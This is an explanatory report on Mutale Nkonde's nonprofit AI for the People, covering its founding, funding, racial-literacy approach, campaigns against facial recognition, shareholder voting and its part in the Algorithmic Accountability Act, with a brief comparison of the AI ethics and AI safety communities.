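# AI for the People: Mutale Nkonde's racial justice and AI policy nonprofit

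## What is AI for the People, and who runs and funds it?

AI for the People is a small nonprofit in Brooklyn, New York, that campaigns against racial bias in artificial intelligence (AI) and other automated systems. Mutale Nkonde, a journalist turned technology policy adviser, founded it and is its chief executive. The organisation has run media projects for Black audiences, researched political disinformation, argued for federal legislation, and advised companies and United Nations bodies. In 2025 it began voting as a shareholder in large technology companies.

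Most of this work concerns algorithmic bias, in which an automated system gives systematically worse results to one group of people than to another. Suppose an employer trains a program to sort job applications, using the firm's hiring decisions from the past twenty years. If managers seldom hired Black applicants, the program can learn to mark down whatever sets those applicants' résumés apart, such as a degree from a historically Black college. It then rejects qualified Black candidates more often than equally qualified white ones, even though the employer never gave it data on race.

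Much of the public information about the organisation comes from short speaker biographies published by conferences and institutes. Speakers usually supply these themselves, and several dates differ between Nkonde's biographies. The fellowship hosts, the funders and the tax authority are more reliable sources for dates.

### Nkonde's career

Nkonde started in broadcasting. At the BBC she produced long documentaries on contemporary Black British culture, according to *Mutale Nkonde*, a profile from the Notre Dame Institute for Advanced Study. London Speaker Bureau says she moved into technology in 2013 as a community coding advocate, a job in which she dealt with Google's external relations team.

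She later became a fellow at Data & Society, a New York research institute that studies the social effects of technology. There, according to Data & Society's *Mutale Nkonde*, she founded the Dorothy Vaughan Tech Symposium, a series of briefings on Capitol Hill. She also worked with the office of Yvette Clarke, a Democratic congresswoman from Brooklyn, on the team that introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would require companies to test their automated systems for harm. In the same period she co-wrote a report on racial literacy in technology companies.

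Nkonde then held several fellowships, some of them at the same time. She spent the 2019–20 academic year at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, where she planned an ethnographic study of how congressional staff learn about AI policy. Stanford PACS's *Mutale Nkonde* lists her as a non-resident fellow at the university's Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society from 2019 to 2021. European Forum Alpbach's *Mutale Nkonde* dates the Stanford fellowship to 2017, and slips like this make the biographies hard to rely on. Notre Dame made her a faculty fellow for 2020–21, with a project to write a guide to facial recognition for Black advocates and other advocates of colour. At that time she also owned Opps Management LLC, a consultancy that advised companies and nonprofits on diversity. She has been a visiting policy fellow at Oxford since October 2023, according to Oxford Internet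 Institute's *Mutale Nkonde*.

### When the organisation began

Nkonde started AI for the People in March 2020, according to her biographies from Trellis and Critical Race Digital Studies, which share much of their wording. But the Oxford Internet Institute and HOPE Global Forums pages on her credit the organisation with leading the advocacy for the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which Clarke introduced in 2019.

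The March date is when the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, ruled that the corporation was tax-exempt, according to *AI FOR THE PEOPLE INC*, an online listing of IRS data. The corporation had applied on Form 1023-EZ, the short version for small charities. A group can exist before its tax ruling, and MacArthur Foundation's *AI for the People*, the grant record of one of its main funders, twice gives 2019 as the start. But according to Stanford's account, at the beginning of 2020 AI for the People was still an organisation that Nkonde "envisioned". She probably had the name and the plan in 2019 and an operating charity from March 2020. A certificate of incorporation would settle the founding date.

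Either way, the 2019 advocacy looks like Nkonde's own work rather than the organisation's. Data & Society and Salzburg Global's *Mutale Nkonde*, the most recently updated biography, both place it in her fellowship at Data & Society.

AI for the People is an independent public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts, and the organisation can take grants directly rather than through a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives money for a group with no tax exemption of its own.

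### Changes of mission

Nkonde first meant to run a policy organization. But according to London Speaker Bureau, she had found it hard to advance the bills in Congress. In 2020, the pandemic and the movement for Black lives brought the subject a much larger audience. According to Stanford PACS, she concluded that her television experience would be as useful as her policy experience, because communications work comes before policy and informs it.

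The tax listing describes AI for the People as a "nonprofit creative agency" that would use journalism, television, music and film to build a shared understanding of "an anti racist technical future". Fast Company's *Mutale Nkonde* describes a more specific plan to train people from under-represented groups to use those media to tell stories about technology. One 2020 project, Black Disinformation Resistors, aimed to use hip-hop culture to teach Black audiences how AI systems affect the political information they see, according to *Mutale Nkonde*, a page from Stanford's centre for the study of race and ethnicity (CCSRE).

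By 2021 the creative agency had become a communications agency. Nathan Cummings Foundation's *Mutale Nkonde*, a profile from that year, describes two lines of work. The first concerned government surveillance, such as police use of facial recognition and the FBI's use of location data. Council on Foundations' *Mutale Nkonde* reports that AI for the People co-produced a film with Amnesty International for Ban the Scan, a campaign against facial recognition. The second concerned disinformation. AI for the People planned to analyse social media, find false or misleading content and reduce people's engagement with it. The main product of this work was a study of the 2020 election, which the journal that published it later retracted.

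Later descriptions of AI for the People emphasized policy again. The European Forum Alpbach introduced Nkonde in 2024 as head of a nonprofit "focusing on responsible AI policy", and Trellis describes the organization as "a public sector Responsible AI Team that focuses on product policy". Both use the language of technology companies, where a responsible AI team checks products for harm and product policy sets the rules on what a product may do. "Public sector" doesn't quite fit, since AI for the People is a private charity and not part of any government.

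Some of this change is relabelling. As late as 2023 the MacArthur Foundation was still funding a "public interest communications firm" that used popular culture and entertainment media, and Nkonde had been advising Clarke's office before the creative agency existed. The intended audience does seem to have changed. Early descriptions are about educating Black communities, while Salzburg Global describes a service that advises "major decision makers".

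### Shareholder activism

Shareholders in a US company can generally vote on proposals at its annual meeting, usually by proxy, without attending. AI for the People began voting as a shareholder in 2025, according to Salzburg Global's biography of Nkonde. The biography lists among the "earliest victories" the organisation's vote for Microsoft to research misinformation and disinformation in its generative AI models. The organisation also voted at Apple to protect the company's diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes.

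The Microsoft proposal, which asked the company for a report on AI misinformation and disinformation, lost at the annual meeting on 10 December 2024. It won 18.67% of the vote, about 957 million votes to 4.17 billion, according to Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2024), a filing with the US securities regulator. That was down from over 21% when shareholders first voted on it, according to *AI Misinformation and Disinformation*, a page from Open MIC, one of the groups behind the proposal. The proposal was not on the ballot in December 2025, when shareholders rejected all six outside proposals, as Microsoft (2025) reported.

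Campaigners often treat a losing vote as progress, because a large minority can embarrass a board into acting. Open MIC quotes a trade publication that called the first result "impressive" for a new proposal. Nkonde may be using "victory" in that sense, but the second vote drew less support than the first, which weakens the claim. Other groups ran the campaign, and AI for the People's part, by its own account, was to vote. Open MIC names Arjuna Capital, Ekō and Azzad Asset Management as its partners, and GeekWire credits Arjuna with submitting the 2024 proposal.

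Its side did win at Apple. A proposal in February 2025 asked the company to consider abolishing its inclusion and diversity programme, and only 2.32% of votes went in favour, according to *Request to Cease DEI Efforts at Apple Inc*, a record kept by the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment. The margin was too large for any small shareholder to have affected the outcome. Even so, Fortune (2025) reported that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, warned after the vote that the company might have to change its policies as the law on DEI changed.

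### Money

AI for the People does not publish financial statements or post its tax return on its website, according to *Ai for the People Inc*, its page on the US charity-rating site Charity Navigator. The *AI FOR THE PEOPLE INC* listing gives its 2022 revenue as $934,125 and its total assets as $289,411. It would take the full returns to establish how the organisation spent the money and how many people it employs.

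The nonprofit's income is clearer, because US foundations must report their grants. Grantable's *Ai for the People Inc* lists 19 grants from these reports, made by nine funders and worth a total of $2.43 million between 2020 and 2024.

| Funder | Total | Years | Purpose on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacArthur Foundation | $570,000 | 2020–2024 | A study of groups working on AI and communities of colour ($20,000), then general operations |
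| Craig Newmark Foundation | $450,000 | 2022–2023 | General |
| Surdna Foundation | $400,000 | 2023–2024 | General support |
| Mitchell Kapor Foundation | $300,000 | 2023–2024 | "Actionable AI" project |
| Ford Foundation | $300,000 | 2021–2022 | General support |
| Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors | $265,000 | 2022–2024 | General; science and technology |
| Lenfest Institute for Journalism | $125,000 | 2020–2021 | None given |
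| MoveOn.org Civic Action | $15,000 | 2020 | General support |
| Guild of Future Architects Foundation | $5,000 | 2020 | Place in an incubator |

Funders' own records confirm most of what can be checked. The MacArthur Foundation reports grants of $20,000, $200,000 and $350,000, which add up to the same $570,000. The Ford Foundation's *Ai for the People, Inc* lists the $300,000 as approved in May 2021 and describes its purpose more specifically than "general support", as leadership in researching and countering disinformation for Black communities and other communities of colour. The Lenfest Institute, which supports local news, lists a $75,000 grant, but its other $50,000 appears only in the tax data.

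Grants grew from $90,000 in 2020 to $775,000 in 2023, then fell to $675,000 in 2024. About three quarters of the total was general support, which a charity can spend on any part of its work. Grants for 2022 come to $465,000, about half of the organisation's reported revenue that year. The rest could have come from individual donations, fees for advice or talks, and grants that the organisation recorded in a different year from the funder.

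### Advising TikTok and the United Nations

Nkonde joined TikTok's content advisory council in 2020, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. TikTok (2020) had announced the council that March as a group of outside experts on content moderation. Its members included Hany Farid, a specialist in detecting faked images and video. They were to meet TikTok's US leaders every few months, starting with misinformation and election interference, according to GW Law's *Nunziato Named Chair of TikTok Advisory Council* (2020).

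AI for the People was also studying and campaigning on election disinformation that year. An adviser can press for better rules from inside a company, but the company gains some credibility from the adviser's name, and the adviser has a reason to go easy on it in public. Nkonde's biographies do not address this objection. They present her council seat as a credential and a source of ideas. According to Salzburg Global, her years on the council inspired her doctoral research on how far-right narratives spread from white to Black communities. Grantable's list of funders does not include TikTok, but the list covers grants reported in tax-exempt funders' filings and would not show a company's fee to an adviser.

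The UN work is harder to assess. The Oxford Internet Institute mentions membership of a UN round table on AI from 2020 and input to the UN Business and Technology Project from 2023. Swoogo's event biography, *Mutale Nkonde*, also mentions a campaign for a planned UN declaration on the rights of people of African descent to treat freedom from algorithmic bias as a human right. Neither source shows what the UN bodies did with the advice. There is firmer evidence that Nkonde took part in at least one UN event, since the UN human rights office (OHCHR) has a speaker page, *Mutale Nkonde*, for the fourth session of a forum it runs.

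According to Salzburg Global's biography of Nkonde, last updated in February 2026, she was still chief executive and was working on a doctorate in digital humanities at Cambridge. The organisation advised decision makers and worked on shareholder voting, and it hoped to continue the latter, according to Critical Race Digital Studies. How active it was by February 2026 is uncertain. The updated biography still refers to a UNESCO meeting in June 2025 as a future event, and the newest grants in Grantable's list date from 2024, although foundations' filings come out late, so newer grants may not be listed yet.

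## How does it explain racial harm from AI, and where does it stand on AI safety?

AI for the People took its explanation of racial harm from *Advancing Racial Literacy in Tech*, a short report that Nkonde wrote with Daniels and Mir at Data & Society before her own organisation existed. The report argues that technology companies release biased products because their staff don't understand how race works, and that believing code is neutral keeps them from learning. Safiya Noble, a scholar consulted for the report, said that people in the industry often insist algorithms are "simply math, and math can't discriminate".

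Their best evidence against that belief is a 2013 study by Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor. A colleague had searched for Sweeney's name online and got an ad asking whether she had been arrested, though she never had been. Sweeney then collected thousands of ads shown for first names more common among Black or white babies. For the Black names, the ads suggested an arrest record 81–86% of the time on Reuters and 92–95% of the time on Google. White names did not have this effect, but Daniels and colleagues give no figure for them, so the size of the gap is unclear. In their view, the ad system worked as intended, but its designers had not thought about race.

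### Racial literacy

The remedy they propose is racial literacy, the ability to recognise how racism works in institutions and technologies, to talk about it and to act on it. The knowledge part consists of six ideas, which they credit to a 2004 article by France Winddance Twine on Black Britain:

- Racism is a current problem, not a historical one.
- Race interacts with class, gender and sexuality.
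- People learn racial identities through social practice.
- People need a vocabulary to discuss race and racism.
- They also need to read racial codes correctly.
- Whiteness has a symbolic value.

Before using home addresses in a credit model, an engineer who understood this might ask whether an address in a segregated city was a proxy for race.

The emotional part is about handling racial tension at work. Daniels and colleagues describe five stages: denying the problem, staying out of the discussion, feeling compelled to tell everyone what one now understands, recognising structural racism fairly easily, and committing to work against it. They took the stages from a blog post about how white people become aware of race, so they fit a white manager better than a Black one.

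The report's guidance on action is its least detailed part. Companies are meant to turn insights into plans using ordinary management methods, but the report contains no procedure for checking a product, and an assessment tool was still a planned next step.

The report argues that it is not enough for technology companies to recruit more widely, promote "diversity and inclusion" and train staff about implicit bias, or prejudice that people are unaware they hold. Companies had already tried these measures, and Facebook's workforce was still only 2% Black and 4% Latinx. People in the industry told the researchers that talk of diversity is often a way to avoid discussing race, because staff can say "background" or "experience" instead. The few Black and Latinx employees then have to educate their colleagues on top of their own jobs.

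This is good evidence that companies missed their hiring goals, but much weaker evidence that meeting them wouldn't help. The report itself cites research linking diverse workforces to better financial results.

Trainers commonly measure implicit bias with the implicit association test, a computer exercise that records how strongly a person connects a group, such as Black people, with words such as "good" or "bad". According to the report, two decades of diagnosing bias this way have failed, and the idea that brains are "hard-wired" for prejudice leaves people with no way to change. Its evidence for the failure is a magazine article criticising the test, but the training could still be useful even if the test is poor. The report also cites a psychology paper on "unlearning" automatic biases to show that adults can acquire racial literacy, but that paper suggests implicit bias isn't hard-wired.

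Data & Society's 2019 announcement of the report, *Advancing Racial Literacy in Tech*, presents it as a move from implicit bias to racism "at a systems-level". The systemic argument is stronger, because the ads Sweeney studied could have come from a company whose engineers all showed no bias on the implicit association test.

It is unclear how well racial literacy works. In remarks that the Berkman Klein Center (2019) republished from VentureBeat, Nkonde said that barriers "came up in the interviews", chiefly that people "don't want to acknowledge race". The report doesn't state how many people the researchers interviewed or how they chose them. It also claims that racial literacy has "already proven effective" in medicine, but it cites thin support for this claim about how doctors treat patients: a book about schools, an article about doctoral students and another about a nursing school.

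*Racial Literacy in Tech*, a page from the New York City schools' computer science programme, CS4All, quotes the definition and describes training for teachers on handling racially stressful moments in class.

### From a film to a law

Racial literacy was first meant for companies to learn, and AI for the People wanted to bring it to the public and legislators. An early Fast Company biography of Nkonde describes the aim as giving researchers, policymakers and advocates a shared "racially literate lens".

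Nkonde explained the reasoning in an interview for Roddy Schrock's *Informer* podcast, recorded around 2021. Machine learning systems make predictions from past data, and developers choose the data. If they train a facial recognition system mostly on white men's faces, it will work best on white men. People who might notice the gap rarely have the power to delay a product, and investors who don't ask for fairness get whatever does the job fastest. The technology could be "agnostic", she said, but people build it in a racist and sexist society.

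Her plan for changing this has roughly four steps:

1. A film, song or piece of journalism shows an automated system affecting particular people.
2. The audience stops seeing the system as neutral and starts to care about it.
3. Black communities press for change, and the public conversation gives lawyers and politicians "permission to go forward".
4. Legislators support rules against the harm.

The Nathan Cummings Foundation's *2021 Finalist* calls the method "entertainment education", meaning teaching through entertainment. The foundation adds that the organisation helps Black communities deal with policymakers, which is part of the third step.

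The clearest example is a five-minute film about facial recognition that AI for the People developed with Amnesty International and Rada Studios. Set in Brownsville, Brooklyn, it tells the stories of two Black New Yorkers. Nkonde had helped draft the No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act, a bill about biometric recognition in people's homes, and had struggled to explain it to busy congressional offices. Policymakers "get bombarded with white papers", she told Schrock, but nobody sends them art. With the film, she could ask for six minutes of their time. She said viewers responded by asking how they could support the bill. The organisation was also arranging parties in Brownsville where residents would watch the film and talk about community power.

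The film's subjects are probably the tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers, a Brownsville complex of more than 700 flats. Amnesty International's *Ban The Scan New York City* describes their case. In 2018 the landlord sought state approval to install facial recognition cameras. Tenants who handed out flyers about the plan received pictures of themselves from the existing security cameras, marked with their apartment numbers, and letters warning of fines for loitering. In April 2019 lawyers filed a legal action on behalf of 130 residents. The landlord dropped the plan that November.

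Amnesty says the tenants gained attention by working with legal, technology and media organisations, so journalism may well have helped. But they won through organising and legal pressure, more than a year before Amnesty launched its campaign with AI for the People. Their case fits Nkonde's remark that change comes "when ordinary people get fed up" better than the idea that art has to come first.

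The weakest part of the plan is the step from awareness to policy. The evidence that the film influenced legislators is Nkonde's memory of their reactions. She doesn't say how many offices saw it or whether any of them went on to sponsor the bill. Offices that accept a meeting about facial recognition are also more likely to be sympathetic already, and they can ask how to help without committing to anything. A fair test would be to show the film to a random half of a group of offices and compare how many in each half later backed the bill, but Nkonde offers no such comparison.

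A short film can make a bill easier to understand, but even if it persuaded everyone who watched it, the bill might not get out of committee. Nkonde blamed the earlier failures partly on who was in charge, naming Donald Trump, Mitch McConnell in the Senate and Paul Ryan in the House, although Ryan had left Congress by the time Clarke introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019.

The coalition calling for New York City to ban police use of facial recognition was still at work in November 2025, according to Amnesty International (2025), nearly five years after its campaign began.

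Nkonde also thinks tone matters. She said other advocates left audiences depressed by telling them the technology was terrible and should be banned, while her organisation invited them to imagine an alternative. The difference is smaller than she suggests. Amnesty International's *Ban dangerous facial recognition technology that amplifies racist policing*, the statement that launched the joint campaign, quotes her saying that facial recognition "should be banned".

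Nkonde told Schrock that a television piece on facial recognition featuring AI for the People had received a news Emmy nomination. The nomination is some evidence that the piece was well made, but it doesn't measure the piece's effect on audiences.

### Bias in language models

Sweeney's ads and the Brownsville cameras predate the chatbots that most people now think of as AI. Language models learn from huge quantities of human writing and pick up its prejudices. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, argues in Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) that the internet reflects the views of dominant groups, and calls even Wikipedia "overwhelmingly Western and male".

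The Brussels Times' *Is AI racist?* (2026) reports that AI systems have associated African American English disproportionately with negative stereotypes, and that assistants have offered safety advice merely because a user mentioned being with an Algerian or Lebanese person. Hugues Bersini, a computer scientist at the Université libre de Bruxelles, told the newspaper that AI cannot be racist because it has no feelings or intentions, and that it reflects the people behind the data and the algorithms. The disagreement is mostly about the word "racist", since algorithmic bias requires only that one group gets worse results, whatever the cause.

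The premise that AI can disadvantage Black people without anyone intending it is sound, but examples like these can't show how often today's chatbots do so. Researchers could measure that with Sweeney's approach, by sending a model the same request many times, changing only the name or the dialect, and counting how often the answers differ. They would need to repeat the counts regularly, because companies often replace their models and a result for one model may not hold for the next.

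### AI ethics and AI safety

People who worry about AI fall loosely into two communities. The AI ethics community focuses on present harms such as discrimination, while the AI safety community focuses on severe risks from increasingly capable systems. They disagree about which problems deserve more attention and money.

The best argument on the ethics side is that the harm is already happening to identifiable people, and that governments know enough to act. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said that AI is "already reproducing human biases" (allAfrica, *UN Rights Chief Warns AI Bias, Police Discrimination Are Deepening Systemic Racism*, 2026). Delay may also make the harm harder to undo. The legal scholar Spencer Overton argues that removing safeguards against bias builds exclusion into the technology of the future (Hendrix, *How Trump's AI Policy Promotes Ethnonationalism*, 2026).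 Estimates of the risk of catastrophe are much less reliable. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune (2026) that the chance of human extinction from AI is "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess.

The safety side replies that extinction is permanent and would also kill everyone the ethics side wants to protect, so even a small chance of it matters enormously. Krueger (2026), a safety researcher at the University of Montreal, argues that preventing extinction should override other priorities, because no other kind of resilience is worth anything if humanity dies out. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, has put the odds of extinction at 10% to 20%. Companies also cannot be relied on to stop by themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that Stuart Russell, who founded a safety research centre at Berkeley, believes the heads of the main AI companies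 want to "disarm" but that competitors would overtake any who did so alone.

The two sides can agree that companies should test systems before release, but they would test for different things. A test for catastrophic danger would not catch a simple program that unfairly rejects Black tenants, and a test for racial bias would not catch a very powerful model that treats every race alike but might escape human control.

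Nkonde's words place her work on the ethics side, but they don't settle what she thinks of the safety side. *AI for the People Remarks on AI Liability*, her 2023 statement to a Senate forum, uses the phrase "AI safety" once. She wanted Congress to pay for civil servants who could interpret companies' impact assessments and write federal standards "around AI safety". The assessments she described would cover how easily someone could compromise a system, whether it complied with discrimination law and whether it should encrypt sensitive data such as health records. Safety here means protecting consumers, and the statement does not mention extinction or loss of control.

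Her other remarks are also about bias, though she doesn't oppose AI. The VII Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence and the Threat to the Real* introduces a 2024 interview with her about racism in the data behind language models and how it shapes AI-generated images. Dayton Weekly's *Could ChatGPT erase a legacy of Black excellence?*, a first-person essay from early 2023 that is probably hers, describes feeling excited by each new use of AI, then dreading that its makers hadn't considered equity. On the *Informer* podcast, she said she loves technology and described a project that uses sensors and imagery to help small farmers in the Caribbean decide which land to fertilise.

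None of these sources includes an explicit statement from Nkonde on catastrophic risk. She may think it is remote, or she may leave the subject to others.

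## What has it asked US lawmakers to do, and what came of it?

Nkonde has mainly asked Congress to require large companies to test their automated systems for bias and other harms. Yvette Clarke has introduced a bill that would do this, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, in four successive Congresses, but it has never left committee. Clarke's bill against facial recognition in federally funded housing, which Nkonde says she helped draft, has not become law either.

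### How the Algorithmic Accountability Act would work

The current Senate version, U.S. Congress' *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), would apply to companies that use automated systems to make critical decisions. It would cover those with average annual receipts above $50 million, equity worth more than $250 million, or data on more than a million people, households or devices. Smaller suppliers would also have duties if they expect one of these companies to use their systems for critical decisions, with a threshold of $5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity.

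A critical decision is one that seriously affects a person's access to, or the cost of, education, work, utilities, family planning, financial services, health care, housing or legal services. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could add to the list.

Each company would have to carry out an impact assessment before using a system and keep testing it afterwards. The assessment would cover:

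- the process that the system replaces, and that process's known faults
- the people the company consulted, and why it rejected any of their advice
- how well the system works in tests and in use, including differences by race, sex, age and disability
- where the data came from, and how well it represents the people affected
- privacy and security
- whether people get notice, and whether they can opt out or appeal
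- likely harms, what the company did about them, and why it left any in place

The company would keep the full assessment and send the FTC a summary before launch and every year after. The FTC would publish anonymised trends and a searchable database of systems. It would also get 75 more staff, and the FTC and state attorneys general could sue companies.

The FTC would have two years to write the rules, which would take effect two years later, so a bill passed in early 2027 might not bind anyone until 2031.

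### Testing a tenant-screening tool

The sponsors' example of a harmful system is a tool that landlords use to screen tenants. The Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), a summary of the bill's previous version, cites a lawsuit alleging that one such tool disproportionately rejected Black and Hispanic renters because it relied on credit history and ignored federal housing vouchers. A voucher pays part of the rent, so an applicant's credit history is a less reliable guide to whether the landlord will get paid.

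Suppose a property company with receipts of $60 million a year wants to buy such a tool from a supplier with receipts of $8 million. Both would have to assess it. The property company's assessment might go like this:

1. It describes how its staff choose tenants now and what has gone wrong with that, and it consults a tenants' group.
2. It runs the tool on past applications. The tool approves 70% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants.
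3. It traces most of the gap to voucher holders with poor credit.
4. It asks the supplier to take vouchers into account, then tests the tool again. If it leaves the gap in place, it has to record a compelling, non-discriminatory reason.
5. It sends the FTC a summary that includes the difference in approval rates.

A rejected applicant would learn much less. The FTC would publish only a limited part of each company's report, although Legisletter's *H.R. 5511*, a guide to the House bill, describes companies filing "public reports". The database would name the company, the type of decision and, where possible, the data sources, and it would link to any instructions for contesting a decision. It would not have to include the 70% and 50% figures. The applicant would also gain no right to appeal, since the company would only have to assess whether it offers one.

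The second step also requires the company to know or estimate applicants' race. It could estimate race from ZIP codes, but it could also report that the test was infeasible because it lacked the data, which is a serious gap in a law meant to find racial bias.

### Four versions

The 2019 bill was vaguer. It covered "high-risk" automated systems and "high-risk" information systems, according to *Proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act Targets Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an analysis by the law firm Jones Day. It had the same $50 million threshold for receipts and applied to data brokers of any size.

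The sponsors rewrote the bill for 2022 after speaking to dozens of experts and advocacy groups, according to the Office of Congresswoman Yvette Clarke (2022). The new version focused on critical decisions and added the public database and the 75 FTC staff. The 2023 version kept all of these. The 2025 House bill, H.R. 5511, has the same size thresholds as the Senate bill but uses the term "covered algorithms", which includes programs that rank information or help a person decide, according to Congress Docket's *To direct the Federal Trade Commission to require impact assessments*.

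Political support has barely changed. The 2019 House bill had 32 sponsors, all Democrats, and died after its referral to a subcommittee, according to *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* (2019), a page on LegiScan, which tracks legislation. H.R. 5511 had 31 sponsors, also all Democrats. Clarke introduced it on 19 September 2025, and the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee the same day. LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) showed no further action by the end of August 2026. Only five of the committee's 54 members had cosponsored the bill by May 2026, according to Legisletter, so most of the committee's 24 Democrats had not. The Senate bill was also still in committee in early September. Both bills lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

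### Cost and self-assessment

The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act* (2019) objected that the first bill's definition of "high-risk" covered too many kinds of system. The think tank wanted Congress to study the problem further before legislating. The 2022 version partly addresses the complaint about breadth, because its list of critical decisions is easier to apply than a general idea of risk.

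On cost, the sponsors' 2023 summary calls the bill a "targeted response" that avoids new agencies, "burdensome licensing regimes" and broad new liability. The 2025 text also directs the FTC to consider the burden on companies, and many duties apply only "to the extent possible". But the summary doesn't estimate the cost of an assessment. The cost objection is probably strongest for suppliers with about $5 million in receipts, which are not large companies.

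The other main objection is that companies would audit themselves. Kaminski and Selbst (2019), in *The Legislation That Targets the Racist Impacts of Tech*, called the first bill a good start that might not be robust enough to hold technology companies accountable. Even a supporter, the racial justice group Color of Change, said in 2022 that companies' own audits were only "a first step".

The sponsors answer that the FTC would set the rules for assessments, see the summaries and have the staff to enforce the law. This would catch a company that skipped its assessment, but it would be much less useful against one that chose a flattering test, because the FTC would not automatically receive the full assessment. Keeping full assessments private does help address the concern, which congress.wiki (2025) lists among the bill's drawbacks, that reporting could expose trade secrets. The sponsors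 can't fully satisfy both sets of critics, and the current text leans towards protecting companies.

Independent audits would be better than self-assessment. The current bill mentions them only as one way to consult outsiders. A newer bill, which Senator Edward Markey introduced in December 2025, would require them where harm is plausible, according to congress.wiki (2025). Clarke sponsored a House counterpart, U.S. Congress' *AI Civil Rights Act* (2025), so she seems to accept that self-assessment isn't enough.

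### Nkonde's part in the bill

Several sources say Nkonde was involved early in the 2019 bill, but they describe her role differently. Her biography in the hearing record of the U.S. Congress (2022) gives the fullest account. It says she told Clarke, her representative, that systems used to sort résumés, decide bail and recognise faces were biased against Black people, and then worked with Clarke's team on the drafting. TPInsights' *Black Lawmakers are in the Fight to Regulate Tech (Part II)* reports that she worked with Clarke to introduce the House bill. Her colleagues at Data & Society described a smaller role in a note to *Accountable Algorithmic Futures*, which lists her "among those who briefed" Clarke.

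Nkonde was clearly one of the bill's early advisers. She told MIT Technology Review in 2019 that the draft came out of many months of discussion between legislators, researchers and other experts. None of these accounts identifies a provision that she wrote.

The bill also covers only some of the issues she raised with Clarke. It covers résumé sorting as a critical decision about work, but its list of critical decisions doesn't include bail, and the FTC has no power over courts or police forces.

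Data & Society also says Nkonde was on the team behind Clarke's DEEP FAKES Accountability Act, first introduced in 2019. The bill would require people who make realistic fake video or audio of someone to label it as fake. It has not become law.

Nkonde testified to a House committee in 2022, as her biographies say. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Hearing on "Holding Big Tech Accountable"* (2022) lists her, as chief executive of AI for the People, among the witnesses before its consumer protection subcommittee on 1 March. The Algorithmic Accountability Act was one of five bills on the agenda.

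AI for the People formally endorsed the Act later. It was not among the 16 endorsers that Clarke's office listed three weeks before the hearing, or on Wyden's list in 2023. In September 2025, the Office of Congresswoman Yvette Clarke (2025) named it as one of six endorsers and quoted Nkonde as saying the Act would help Americans ensure that AI systems "work as intended" and comply with the law.

### The 2023 statement to senators

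In November 2023 Nkonde took part in an AI Insight Forum, one of a series of closed meetings that Senate leaders held with companies and outside experts. On liability for privacy harms, she argued that product liability law requires consumers to identify a defect and prove that it harmed them, which they can hardly do with an AI system if they can't see how it works or what it did with their data. She wanted Congress to put duties on companies before anyone is harmed.

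She asked for impact assessments to become "boilerplate language across all AI legislation", with the Algorithmic Accountability Act as the model. She also wanted companies to collect only the data they need. Her example was Fog Data Science, which buys location data from people's smartphones and sells police forces access to a searchable database of it.

Her third request was that AI companies get permission before training systems on people's data or creative work. Her legal support for this was weak. She cited a May 2023 Supreme Court ruling against the Andy Warhol Foundation over a silkscreen of the musician Prince based on a photographer's picture. That case was about licensing one image to a magazine, which is very different from training a model on millions of works. Nkonde acknowledged that nobody had yet won such a challenge against an AI product.

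In the statement, Nkonde also proposes federal standards that companies would have to meet "before being given permission to enter the US". Read literally, this would require approval in advance, as with new medicines, which goes well beyond the Algorithmic Accountability Act. It is close to licensing, which the Act's sponsors say their bill avoids. But Nkonde gave the idea only one sentence and may not have meant a full licensing system.

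The same statement bears on a claim in her Oxford Internet Institute biography that the Act's language on impact assessments went into section 207 of H.R. 8152, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022. Section 207 did require large holders of data to assess the impact of certain algorithms, so the two bills share an idea. That doesn't show that one took its wording from the other, or that AI for the People was involved. Nkonde could have mentioned the link in 2023, when she was urging senators to put impact assessments into every AI bill, but she cited H.R. 8152 only for its section 101, on collecting less data. The claim is plausible but unproven, and H.R. 8152 never became law.

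Nkonde does not appear to have held a formal federal advisory post. She was not among the 2022 appointees to the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president.

### Facial recognition in housing

Nkonde has asked for bans on biometric recognition rather than assessments of it. U.S. Congress' *No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act of 2025* (2025), or H.R. 3060, is the latest version of the housing bill she worked on. Starting a year after enactment, it would bar owners of federally assisted rental homes from using facial recognition for surveillance, or in any way that makes it harder for tenants to get fair access to affordable housing. The ban would also cover recognition by fingerprint, iris, voice and gait. The housing department would have to report to Congress on where landlords had used the technology in the previous five years and how it had affected tenants.

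The ban would cover only federally assisted homes, so landlords without federal assistance could still install the cameras. Clarke introduced the bill on 29 April 2025, and it went to the House Financial Services Committee. Her office's announcement doesn't mention AI for the People, and the claim that Nkonde helped draft the bill comes from Nkonde herself.

Its sponsors make two arguments against facial recognition. In the announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Yvette Clarke (2025), Clarke calls the technology "too inaccurate and too defective" to trust, and cosponsor Ayanna Pressley says it worsens the surveillance of people of colour.

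The evidence for the accuracy argument is good but getting old. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested software that checks whether two photos show the same person. Many programs wrongly matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. The gap varied greatly between programs, and developers have had years to improve them, so the figure may not apply to software a landlord would buy today.

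Better software would weaken the accuracy argument, but it could make surveillance worse. An error-free system would have made it easier for the landlord at Atlantic Plaza Towers to penalise minor infractions. The landlord, who used ordinary cameras against the tenants with flyers, had also used surveillance to penalise infractions such as not separating recycling, according to Amnesty International's *Facial Recognition Threatens Your Human Rights*.

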